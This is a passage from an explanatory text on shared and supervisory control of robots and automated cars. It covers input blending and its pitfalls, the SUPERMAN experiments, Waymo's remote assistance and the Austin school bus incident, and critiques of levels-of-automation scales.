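When the goals are equally likely, the robot goes straight ahead, because that brings it closer to both. Once the cup is 90% likely to be the goal, the robot turns toward it. The approximation assumes the uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people would probably find such probing frustrating.

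The software predicts the goal from the operator's inputs alone, which prevents a feedback loop. If it also counted the robot's own movement as evidence of intent, each bit of help towards the cup would raise the estimated probability that the cup was the goal, even if the operator wanted something else.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried this method and blending on three objects. They finished significantly faster and used significantly less input with the new method. Yet they tended to prefer blending, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). That preference was not statistically significant in so small a group, but the expected preference for the faster method did not appear either. Several participants disliked unexpected movements, and those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help. Others learned to let the robot move mostly on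 its own and only nudged it towards the right object.

### Two safe inputs and a collision

Averaging can fail even when neither party has made a mistake. Suppose a robot is driving at 1 metre a second towards a pillar 2 metres ahead, and has to shift at least 0.6 metres to either side to clear it. The operator steers right at 0.5 metres a second. The automated controller finds the left side slightly better and steers left at the same speed. Either command alone would shift the robot by a full metre before it reached the pillar. Counting right as positive, an even blend gives

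u = 0.5 × (+0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

Changing the weight does not help much. The total shift is 1 − 2a metres, so the robot hits the pillar for any a between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2 the operator gets hardly any help, and above 0.8 the machine overrides an operator who had made a safe choice. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the same dilemma and argues that the problem arises before the averaging, when the software reduces each party's intentions to a single path. If there are several good paths, the average of the two selected need not be one of them. Trautman proves that in such cases blending is not, in general, the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator.

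Trautman would have the software keep several routes in play and pick the best combination. When the operator's intention h is clear, each route f that the machine could take gets a score of

p(f) · exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ)

where p(f) reflects how safe and efficient the route is, and a smaller γ ties the machine more closely to the operator. Suppose the software gives the left route 0.6 and the right route 0.4. The operator is heading 1 metre to the right, and γ is 1. The right route agrees perfectly and keeps its 0.4. The left route is 2 metres away from what the operator wants, so its score falls to 0.6 × e⁻², or 0.08. The robot goes right, and nothing pulls it towards the middle.

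Another objection is to predicting the goal before blending. The operator's input affects the prediction, which shapes u_r, and then enters the blend again as u_h. Trautman argues that this counts the same evidence twice and that there is no principled way to correct for it in the weights.

The operator and the software may choose different sides of the pillar even when they agree on the goal, a doorway beyond it. Predicting the operator's goal to set u_r may therefore not make such conflicts rare. The operator can see what is happening and steer harder, but with an even blend, the operator in the example would have to steer right at 1.1 metres a second from the start, more than twice the original command, just to clear the pillar. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending cannot leave a robot permanently stuck, except in contrived cases such as a controller that exactly cancels every input,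 but this does not rule out collisions.

The most practical reply is to add a collision safeguard. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, accepts that this can work but describes a possible drawback. In one imagined case, a robot faces a crowd waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard detects only people in the way, so it overrides the operator and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where the crowd traps it. Trautman's method would keep the route through the crowd as an unlikely option and follow the operator's input.

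The safeguard in that example discards unsafe human inputs, so it would not have prevented the collision with the pillar, where the human input was safe. To prevent that collision, a safety monitor has to check the blended command. One such monitor is a control barrier function, which keeps a machine within a set of safe states.

Trautman is right about the average, since the arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the case for the proposed replacement is weaker. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, and its proof of optimality assumes that the software's probabilities are correct. If the software has wrongly ruled out a route, the operator may be unable to restore it. The idea has had some use since then. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a probabilistic method for navigation, mentions an application to wheelchairs. Other designers avoid choosing weights. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies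 in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, gives the robot a movement that recovers after a disturbance and treats the operator's input as the disturbance, so the speed of the robot's return to its course determines the mixture.

Shared control can also prevent collisions that the machine would have had alone. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), a preliminary study of a robotic wheelchair, the autonomous mode collided twice because it favoured the shortest route, while the shared mode had no collisions. Two collisions are too few to establish a rate, but the operator's input may be safer than the machine's.

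### Showing the operator what the robot has inferred

If operators cannot see which goal the software has picked, they have to infer it from the robot's movement. Early in a reach, moving towards the cup may look the same as moving towards the bottle.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether it helps to show people the goal a robot has inferred. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm that blended their input with its own. The inference and blending stayed the same while the feedback varied. A tablet drew a box around either the most likely object or all the candidates, with a confidence score for each. In other conditions, a voice gave similar information. Participants also tried the arm without feedback and without any assistance.

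With feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the participant's real goal more often, and participants made fewer corrections. Showing the full set of probabilities did not consistently add to these benefits. Preferences depended on the task. When placing groceries on a shelf, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the candidates and 24% preferred the single box. When sorting recycling from a more cluttered table, 16% preferred all the candidates and 48% the single box. Only 8% and 4%, respectively, preferred assistance without feedback.

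Most experiments tell participants which object to fetch, but people at home change their minds. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) tested a system that also communicates through physical guidance, in a user study where participants kept to one goal, switched partway or kept hesitating between several. Hesitation makes goal prediction hard because there is no correct goal to predict while the person is undecided.

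### What researchers build, and how they test it

Hagenow and colleagues surveyed the field by reviewing 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in two leading robotics journals and one conference. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common input, used in 54 papers. Another 44 used haptic devices, and in 30 the person moved the robot by hand. Signals from the body, such as muscle activity, were used in 23 papers, and spoken or written language in only 4.

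The most common method was optimisation, with 41 papers. The software looks for the command that best satisfies several aims at once, such as staying close to the operator's input and away from obstacles. Input blending came second with 32, so it remains in use despite Trautman's criticism. Inference of intent accounted for 22 papers and virtual fixtures for 14. The survey defines shared control broadly, and its total includes some papers on supervisory control and on traded control, where person and machine take turns.

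The tests are small. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means the researchers demonstrated the system themselves. Among studies with more than two, the median was 10. Most experiments lasted less than an hour. Studies this small and short can detect a large difference in speed, but they provide little evidence about rare failures or how people adapt over months.

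Longer trials do find changes. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports a trial of several days in a home, using a mobile robot controlled through muscle signals. By the last day, tasks took less time with shared control than with teleoperation, at a similar workload. Shared control saved the most time when the robot had to travel between rooms. Teleoperation was sometimes just as fast for work close to the user, who could see the gripper and correct it directly. The assistance also failed on some of the user's own household objects, a problem that laboratory tests with a fixed set of objects might not reveal.

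### What generative models change

Most of the methods above need a list of possible goals, or at least a predefined task. Generative AI models relax this requirement. With a language model, the operator can name the goal, so the software doesn't have to infer it from joystick movements. Vision-language-action models produce the robot's movements directly from camera images and an instruction, so they can supply u_r for a task that nobody programmed.

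Diffusion models, which generate an output by starting from noise and removing it step by step, offer another kind of arbitration. Diffusion for Shared Autonomy adds some noise to the operator's command, then removes it with a model trained on successful movements. The result stays close to the command but looks more like what a competent operator would do. Adding more noise gives the model more influence. The method should help with the pillar, since successful examples pass it on the left or the right and none goes through the middle.

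Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, built a shared-control system around π0.5, a vision-language-action model. On RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot tasks, π0.5 succeeded 46.95% of the time, compared with 35.25% for its predecessor, π0. Song and colleagues observed that such models often interpret the task correctly but fail at the moment of contact, by closing the gripper too early or a little to one side. Their robot therefore responds to a spoken command by reaching for the object by itself. When the wrist camera and the model's output both indicate that the gripper is about to open or close, the system alerts the operator, who takes over the gripper and guides the arm with a joystick.

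During this phase the model keeps contributing. Song and colleagues treat the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement m that the operator intends, and combine it with the model's own distribution over movements by Bayes' rule:

p(m | u_h) ∝ p(u_h | m) · p(m)

The factor p(m) comes from the model, and p(u_h | m) sets how closely the intended movement should match the joystick. If each factor is a single bell curve, with variance σ_r² for the model and σ_h² for the joystick, the most probable movement is exactly the linear blend, with a = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_r²). Trautman derived a similar result in 2015. The two approaches differ when p(m) has several peaks, such as one on each side of a pillar, because the operator's command can then select a peak instead of shifting an average. To run fast enough, Assistron uses a single bell curve as an approximation at each step of the generation,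 so experiments must test how well it keeps such alternatives apart.

In a task where participants rearranged objects to match a picture, Assistron succeeded significantly more often than the model alone and required significantly less effort than the joystick alone. The system was too slow at first. A faster version of the model brought the update rate to 8 times a second, and computing the next movements while the robot was still executing the last ones raised it to 15. Between contacts the robot moves by itself, so the system alternates between shared control and autonomous movement.

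Large models also make arbitration harder in one respect. A blending rule needs a measure of how far to trust u_r, and distance to a known object can't provide one when there is no list of objects. Researchers have begun to use the model's uncertainty about its own output to decide when to ask for help, but Hagenow and colleagues judge that reliable triggers need more work.

### A car that resists its driver

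Lane-keeping assistance is a form of shared control, although drivers may think of it as a safety feature. A camera follows the lane markings. If the car drifts towards a line, a motor turns the steering wheel to bring the car back, and a driver who wants to cross the line feels resistance.

Lane-keeping assistance is shared control while the motor is pushing, because the driver and the software act on the same movement at the same time. The steering column adds their forces together. Selvaggio and colleagues also class it as shared control. It is a form of haptic guidance, so the spring model applies, and a driver with a firm grip overpowers the motor. In the middle of the lane, the motor does nothing and the driver steers alone. A system that only beeps or vibrates at the line is not shared control, because it has no effect on the car's path.

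Lane-keeping systems infer the driver's intent crudely. Many treat the indicator as a sign of an intended lane change and stop resisting the steering. A driver who swerves around a cyclist without indicating may therefore meet the same resistance as one who is falling asleep. The driver's grip on the wheel partly compensates, since an alert driver will steer against the resistance and a sleeping one will not.

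But a driver who grips the wheel firmly can still misjudge the situation. Trautman imagines a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Trautman's method would ignore the driver, because none of the software's routes leads into oncoming traffic. A lane-keeping motor weak enough to let a driver steer around the cyclist would also be too weak to stop this one. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether it is worse to block a driver who is right or to give way to one who is mistaken.

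Some cars steer continuously to stay in the centre of the lane while the driver's hands rest on the wheel. This is still shared control by definition, because both the driver and the car can turn the wheel, but the driver does almost none of the steering. In practice, the driver supervises the automation, watching it and waiting to step in.

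## Supervisory control: the person sets goals and steps in

A driver whose hands rest on the wheel of a self-steering car has become its supervisor. Engineers first designed that role for operators whose machines were too far away to steer. Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 article on manipulators for the Moon and beyond proposed two levels of control. A computer at the remote site runs the arm directly, processing feedback and making simple, routine decisions. The operator occasionally gives the computer a sequence of subgoals, adjusts its settings and makes the decisions it can't.

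They contrasted supervisory control with a robot that would have to handle nearly everything by itself. Both designs need a fairly intelligent machine, but supervisory control assumes from the start that the machine will need help. Niemeyer and colleagues put supervisory control at the opposite extreme from direct control, because the operator's commands and the feedback both stay at a very high level.

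### Fewer commands, fewer waits

Ferrell and Sheridan drew the system as three loops. In the remote loop, the distant computer works toward a short-range goal using its own sensors. The supervisory loop runs through the operator, who sets the goals and can guide the arm directly if necessary. The local loop stays at the operator's desk, where a second computer simulates the remote machine, as in a predictive display.

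Supervisory control reduces waiting because the operator sends fewer commands. An operator who directs a robot arm move by move waits one signal round trip after each move. A signal takes at least 188 seconds to reach Mars, so each round trip takes more than six minutes, and a job of 20 moves involves more than two hours of waiting. If the arm can do the same job as four subgoals, the waiting falls to about 25 minutes.

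A subgoal has to be small enough for the machine to achieve, but people find it hard to spell out steps they normally take without thinking. Ferrell and Sheridan therefore wanted operators to combine words with gestures. To give a command such as "GET (that object)", the operator would type the verb and indicate the object by moving a model arm. They also described Mantran, a programming language for manipulators. Its basic instruction moves the hand in a given direction until a sensor registers contact or the hand has gone a given distance. The program can then branch according to what happened.

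The machine has to plan its own actions between subgoals. One method treats the task as a graph in which each point is a possible state of the hand and the object, and each line is an elementary action with a numerical penalty. The computer looks for the route with the lowest total penalty, so whoever sets the penalties can change the plan without specifying any movements. Suppose a block must move three steps, each step adds 1, and gripping and releasing add 2 each. Carrying the block totals 7. Pushing it totals 3, plus a penalty for the risk of knocking it over. If that risk penalty is 1 per step, pushing totals 6 and the computer pushes the block. If it is 2 per step, pushing totals 9 and the computer carries the block.

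An early experiment showed that operators don't necessarily make good use of automated help. S. G. McCandlish simulated a pair of jaws that moved a block from one hole to another. After many hours of practice, operators could call subroutines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The aim was to use as few commands as possible. Operators eventually needed fewer commands, but not at first, because they got worse at the parts they still did by hand. They seemed to use the subroutines to make the task easier rather than to improve their score. When a subroutine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

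### Five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* lists them in the order in which they occur, and for the robot arm at the cluttered shelf they might look like this:

- Plan: decide which bottle to fetch, how much risk to the others is acceptable, and whether the arm is up to the job.
- Teach: give the arm its instructions in a form it can use, by pointing at the bottle, typing a goal or demonstrating a grip.
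- Monitor: watch whether the arm is reaching for the right bottle and whether anything has gone wrong.
- Intervene: stop the arm, correct it, take over or give it a new goal.
- Learn: use the result to plan better next time, for example by turning the labels to face the camera.

Some versions of the list include diagnosis as a separate function, because an operator may notice that the arm has stopped long before finding out why.

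In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator is a gate when planning and teaching, and a switch when monitoring and intervening. A laboratory operator may perform all five functions within a few minutes, but a company with thousands of machines can split them among engineers, managers and remote staff, and leave some of the monitoring to software.

### The SUPERMAN experiments

Supervisory control was first developed to deal with delay, so it was unclear whether it would also help an operator who faced no delay. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested this at MIT with a computer-controlled arm they called SUPERMAN. The arm was modified from one of Argonne's linked manipulators, and the operator watched it on television, with either one view or two.

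The computer learned a task by demonstration or from typed commands. To repeat it elsewhere, the operator moved the hand to the new starting point, such as a nut, and signalled the computer to begin. The computer shifted the learned movements to the new position and carried them out while checking the forces. To remove a nut, it turned the nut half a turn, pulled back to test whether it was off, and repeated these steps until it was.

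Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control: switches that moved the arm at fixed speeds, a joystick that varied the speed, a hand controller whose position the arm copied, and the same controller with force feedback. The six tasks were taking a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting 13 samples into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and filling a bucket with soil.

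Seven people took part. Brooks had more than 200 hours of practice, four others had about 20 hours of training, and the remaining two had only three hours. No more than three people did any one task, and only one did the valve and digging tasks. A full set of trials would have taken 1,120 runs, but Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680 because the computer always took the same time over some parts.

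The time for a task under supervisory control was

t_total = t_start + t_perform

where t_start is the time the operator needs to position the hand and t_perform is the time the computer needs for the rest. For the two tool tasks, t_start was almost zero because the operator only pressed a button, and those tasks gained the most.

Overall, supervisory control was faster than switches, the joystick and position control without force feedback. Only force-reflecting control was slightly faster, but it led to more errors, such as collisions and dropped objects. The least-trained people benefited most from supervisory control.

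A computer could in principle copy an operator's best movement and match the best manual time, but the one in this experiment lost time on calculations and followed rigid paths, while people with force feedback adapted their movements as they went. Brooks and Sheridan used the result as a guide to improving the software. They expected supervisory control to do even better with a delay or a poor picture, but had not yet tested that. They also noticed that people complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs, even with rests between them, but not during the supervisory runs, which they did back to back.

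With so few participants, one of them an author, the small difference in speed between supervisory and force-reflecting control is less certain than the large advantage over switches. The times also exclude the time spent teaching the computer each task. For a one-off job, that time could cancel the gain, which is a drawback for a method intended for unpredictable places.

Supervisory control also introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, people sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm, working correctly, delivered the sample to the wrong bucket.

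### Cars that ask for help

Remote assistance is a form of supervisory control in which a remote person answers questions or gives advice without driving. Robotaxis are now its main use. The largest US operator, Waymo, described its system in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and, at greater length, in its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. Waymo calls its remote staff agents. A request goes through these steps:

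1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and it usually settles the question before the agent replies.
4. The car checks any reply against current conditions, then uses or rejects it. The agent goes back to the pool.

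Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a route round an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a path and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross.

Waymo objects to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents do not watch any car continuously, so they do very little monitoring, the third function on Sheridan's list. The car's software monitors itself and requests help when it detects a problem. This saves a lot of labour, but the software does not request help for problems it fails to recognise, including errors it makes with high confidence.

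The car and the remote agent divide the work in the same way in a collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car braked by itself, and an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. No remote person could have braked in time, and Waymo says it does not use agents to avoid collisions.

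In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. A specialist team based entirely in the United States handles emergencies and other complex events. In September, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) put the fleet at more than 3,800 but still gave the February figure for agents, so the current ratio is unknown.

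The ratio also says little about how often cars ask. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or some 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If a reply takes 30 seconds, the agents could have answered a question every three miles before running out of time. The figures are compatible with cars that hardly ever need an answer and with cars that need several on every trip. (What happens when many cars ask at once is a separate problem.)

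Median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. Delays of that size can impair remote driving, but they matter less when the car does its own steering and braking. The whole exchange takes seconds, so the agent probably spends most of that time looking and deciding. A slightly old picture would still be a problem for judging whether a gap in traffic is clear, but much less so for judging whether a road is closed.

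### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey put the same questions to seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March 2026, found that all seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way latency given |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information and advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the car proposes | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
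| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, and drive at low speed as a last resort | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Worst case 333 ms |

Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside the hard shoulder, a specialist can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

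The companies gave different reasons for withholding the frequency of requests. Waymo called it a trade secret and added that the raw number was not material, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility said that its rate kept changing and that companies count requests differently. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional instead reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That shows better handling of obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions could still have risen.

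Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies can fairly reply that a car that requests help at the slightest doubt may be safer than one that seldom does, and that judging them by the number of requests would reward them for making their cars request less help. But that number is still needed to work out how often the help is wrong, and one bad answer in a hundred would call for a very different response from one in a million. People outside Waymo also need the number to check the company's statement that requests per mile have fallen.

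The report is less convincing on latency. It warns that each company has set its own threshold and cites the finding by Neumeier and colleagues that driving suffers at 300 milliseconds, but concedes that no research has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. It also treats the fact that the cars pull over when the connection fails as evidence that they rely on remote staff. Interiano, writing for Aurora, describes the same behaviour as proof that they do not, because a lorry that gets no reply can leave the motorway safely by itself. Both readings are partly right, since a vehicle may be able to stop safely without a person but still may need one to finish the journey.

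Every company also said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubted this because of an incident in Austin, Texas.

### A school bus in Austin

The fullest account of the incident is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the agency describes as preliminary. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

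An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in daylight and clear weather, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

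The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the other cars' behaviour prompted the question. The NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, the software treated law-breaking by human drivers as evidence against its own correct decision to stop.

The human agent settled only one question of fact, whether this was a school bus with its signals on. The car's software controlled the path and the motor commands throughout. At the level of the plan, it also decided to stop, to ask the agent, and later to go. But the whole plan depended on the agent's answer, because the car had to wait only if the signals were on.

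### Whether "No" was advice

The agent in Michigan neither steered the car nor told it to move, and so stayed within the industry's standard definition of remote assistance. That definition, which the NTSB uses, covers "information or advice" from a remote person. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

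"Advice", however, implies that the recipient can weigh it against their own judgement. The word fits a suggested path, which the car can check against its sensor data and reject if it runs into a cyclist. In Austin, "answer" would be more accurate, because the software had requested the very fact it could not reliably determine, and the answer came close to being the decision. The road past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The companies' assurances are most believable for physical hazards, but this error was about what a signal meant.

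How much power the agent had depends on what the car would have done without a reply. If the car would have waited indefinitely, the agent controlled whether it proceeded. If it would soon have chosen an action on its own, as Waymo says its cars usually do, the agent had less power and the car might have driven off anyway. The NTSB has not yet said what the car would have done.

A car can still give some weight to its own doubts after an agent has replied. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are on, and agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

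(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

or about one in twelve. That is far too high a risk to take with children crossing, when waiting costs perhaps a minute. If the software had started at 50%, the same "No" would bring the probability down to 1%. A sensible rule would therefore combine both opinions and demand more evidence for going than for staying, perhaps by asking a second agent. This is arbitration again, applied to a fact instead of a movement. Waymo has not published the rule its cars use.

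The question was also badly designed because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made the agent look for the lights specifically, and would have shown investigators which part the agent got wrong. As with the wrong button in the SUPERMAN experiments, the machine correctly carried out a person's mistaken input.

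### What the case shows about staff abroad

Markey's office criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. Those staff need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, although Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. The office also objected that their latency is two-thirds higher.

An agent in Michigan made the Austin error, so moving every agent to the United States would not prevent such mistakes. The error does not show that agents in the Philippines are just as accurate. That would require error rates from each centre for similar questions, which Waymo has not published. The Senate report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US licence, but there is no sign of this yet.

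The report also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. A delay near Waymo's median for its US centres is an unlikely explanation. The car had already stopped for the bus, and four other vehicles had gone past before the agent answered, so the signals had presumably been on for several seconds. An unusually long delay, a poor camera angle, a hurried glance or a misreading of the question could still explain the answer.

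The objection about licences is stronger than the one about latency, since an agent who suggests a path needs to know the rules of the road. But it also has limits, because traffic law varies between US states, and recognising a row of flashing red lights depends more on good eyesight and attention than on having a particular licence.

### Investigations and failed fixes

By January 2026, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen cases like this one, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo had blamed software that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then proceed, and had recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update. A month later, the car on East Oltorf Street visibly did the same thing, but it proceeded after receiving an answer from a human agent. The published accounts do not establish how many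 of the other cases involved an agent.

The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. As of September 2026, the NTSB's account of the January case was still preliminary, and it had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

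In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

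Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers, but that does not help settle the matter, because nearly all vehicles on the road in Austin have human drivers.

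Koopman also points to people at Waymo who had much more power than the agent in Michigan. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking data to avoid the buses. Each of these steps would have been an intervention in Sheridan's sense, by supervisors who had days to think instead of seconds.

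Regulators did intervene at that level in November, over a different problem. California barred Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a police vehicle that was weaving across lanes to slow traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall over closed lanes and over junctions where police direct traffic by hand.

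## Whether the modes form a single scale, and how control changes hands

Teleoperation, shared control and supervisory control seem to lie on a single scale from all human to all machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the best-known version of that scale. It dealt with undersea vehicles, at a time when nobody could build a robot to do such work alone. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the pair wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

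### Ten levels

The original table filled three pages, and most authors reproduce a condensed version. The right-hand column below adds the nearest mode of control.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action | Teleoperation |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Teleoperation with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Teleoperation with advice |
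| 4 | Recommends one option | Teleoperation with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Supervisory control |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Supervisory control |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Supervisory control, with correction only afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Supervisory control, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the event for a report | Hardly any supervision |
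| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Full autonomy |

The condensed version changed the bottom of the scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) notes that in the original, the person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. The original describes teleoperation better, since motor controllers always carry out the operator's decisions.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight, because the person changes from what Baum and Laux call a "gate" to what they call a "switch".

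The scale has no level for shared control, because at every level the decision belongs to one party or passes from one to the other, whereas in shared control both act on the movement at once. An even blend of two steering commands is therefore not level 5. The scale also has no level for a robotaxi that asks a remote agent a question, because in this scheme people make requests and computers report.

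### Four stages instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four. They rate a system separately on gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, each from manual to automatic. They kept the table of ten levels but narrowed its title, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces, to cover only "decision and action selection".

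An airliner's ground proximity warning system scores high on some stages and low on others. It measures the aircraft's height above the ground, works out whether a crash is imminent, and tells the pilot to pull up. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* rates it level 4 on deciding because it recommends a single action. The pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. SUPERMAN, the arm that Brooks and Sheridan taught to remove nuts, has nearly the opposite profile.

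| Stage | Ground proximity warning system | SUPERMAN removing a nut |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | The operator finds the nut on television; the arm senses forces |
| Analysing it | Automatic | The operator judges where to start; the computer tests whether the nut is off |
| Deciding | Level 4 | The operator picks the task; the computer decides when to stop turning |
| Acting | Manual | Automatic |

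An average would put both systems somewhere in the middle, although a pilot who ignores the warning may hit the ground, while SUPERMAN still removes the nut if its operator looks away after pressing the button.

The SUPERMAN column is untidy because the computer goes through all four stages by itself every time it tests the nut. The stages fit a single decision well, but a job made of many decisions needs a set of ratings for each one.

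### The argument against a single scale

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, made a detailed case against levels, and Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, added an objection about human control. Together their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A scale treats functions as separable, so that a designer can move one from the person to the machine and leave the others unchanged. In practice the others change too.
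2. A scale assumes that more automation means less human control, which is not always true.
3. The ten levels describe a single decision, but people apply them to whole machines.
4. A level specifies who does what. It leaves out what the person and the machine need to tell each other, and when.
5. A single level is therefore a poor description of a machine and a poor guide to designing one.

Level 6 shows the trouble with separating functions. In the original wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. The person must therefore watch while the computer prepares to act and have a way to stop it, but Johnson and colleagues point out that the table includes no stop function. Automating the choice of action has created two new jobs, watching and stopping. Sheridan and Verplank would probably have accepted this premise, since they predicted that better computers would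 put greater demands on the remaining human functions.

An operator can have more influence at a higher level of automation than at a lower one. If the robot arm at the cluttered shelf works at level 3, it might offer its operator three ways to reach the solvent bottle but leave out the option of moving the box first. An operator who sees only the list will never consider moving the box. At level 6, another arm shows the whole shelf, outlines the bottle it has picked and reaches for it after ten seconds unless the operator objects. The second operator may well have more influence. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that whoever filters the options can hold more power than whoever chooses among them.

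Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because no one has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high human control and low automation. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman wants designers of complex systems to aim for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer cuts.

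That combination is possible largely because the surgeon and the robot control different things. The surgeon chooses the path of the blade, and the robot regulates its motors. Shneiderman is therefore right about machines as a whole, but the old scale is still roughly right about single decisions, where more automation leaves less human control. If the arm grasps without waiting for approval, the operator can no longer stop it by withholding approval.

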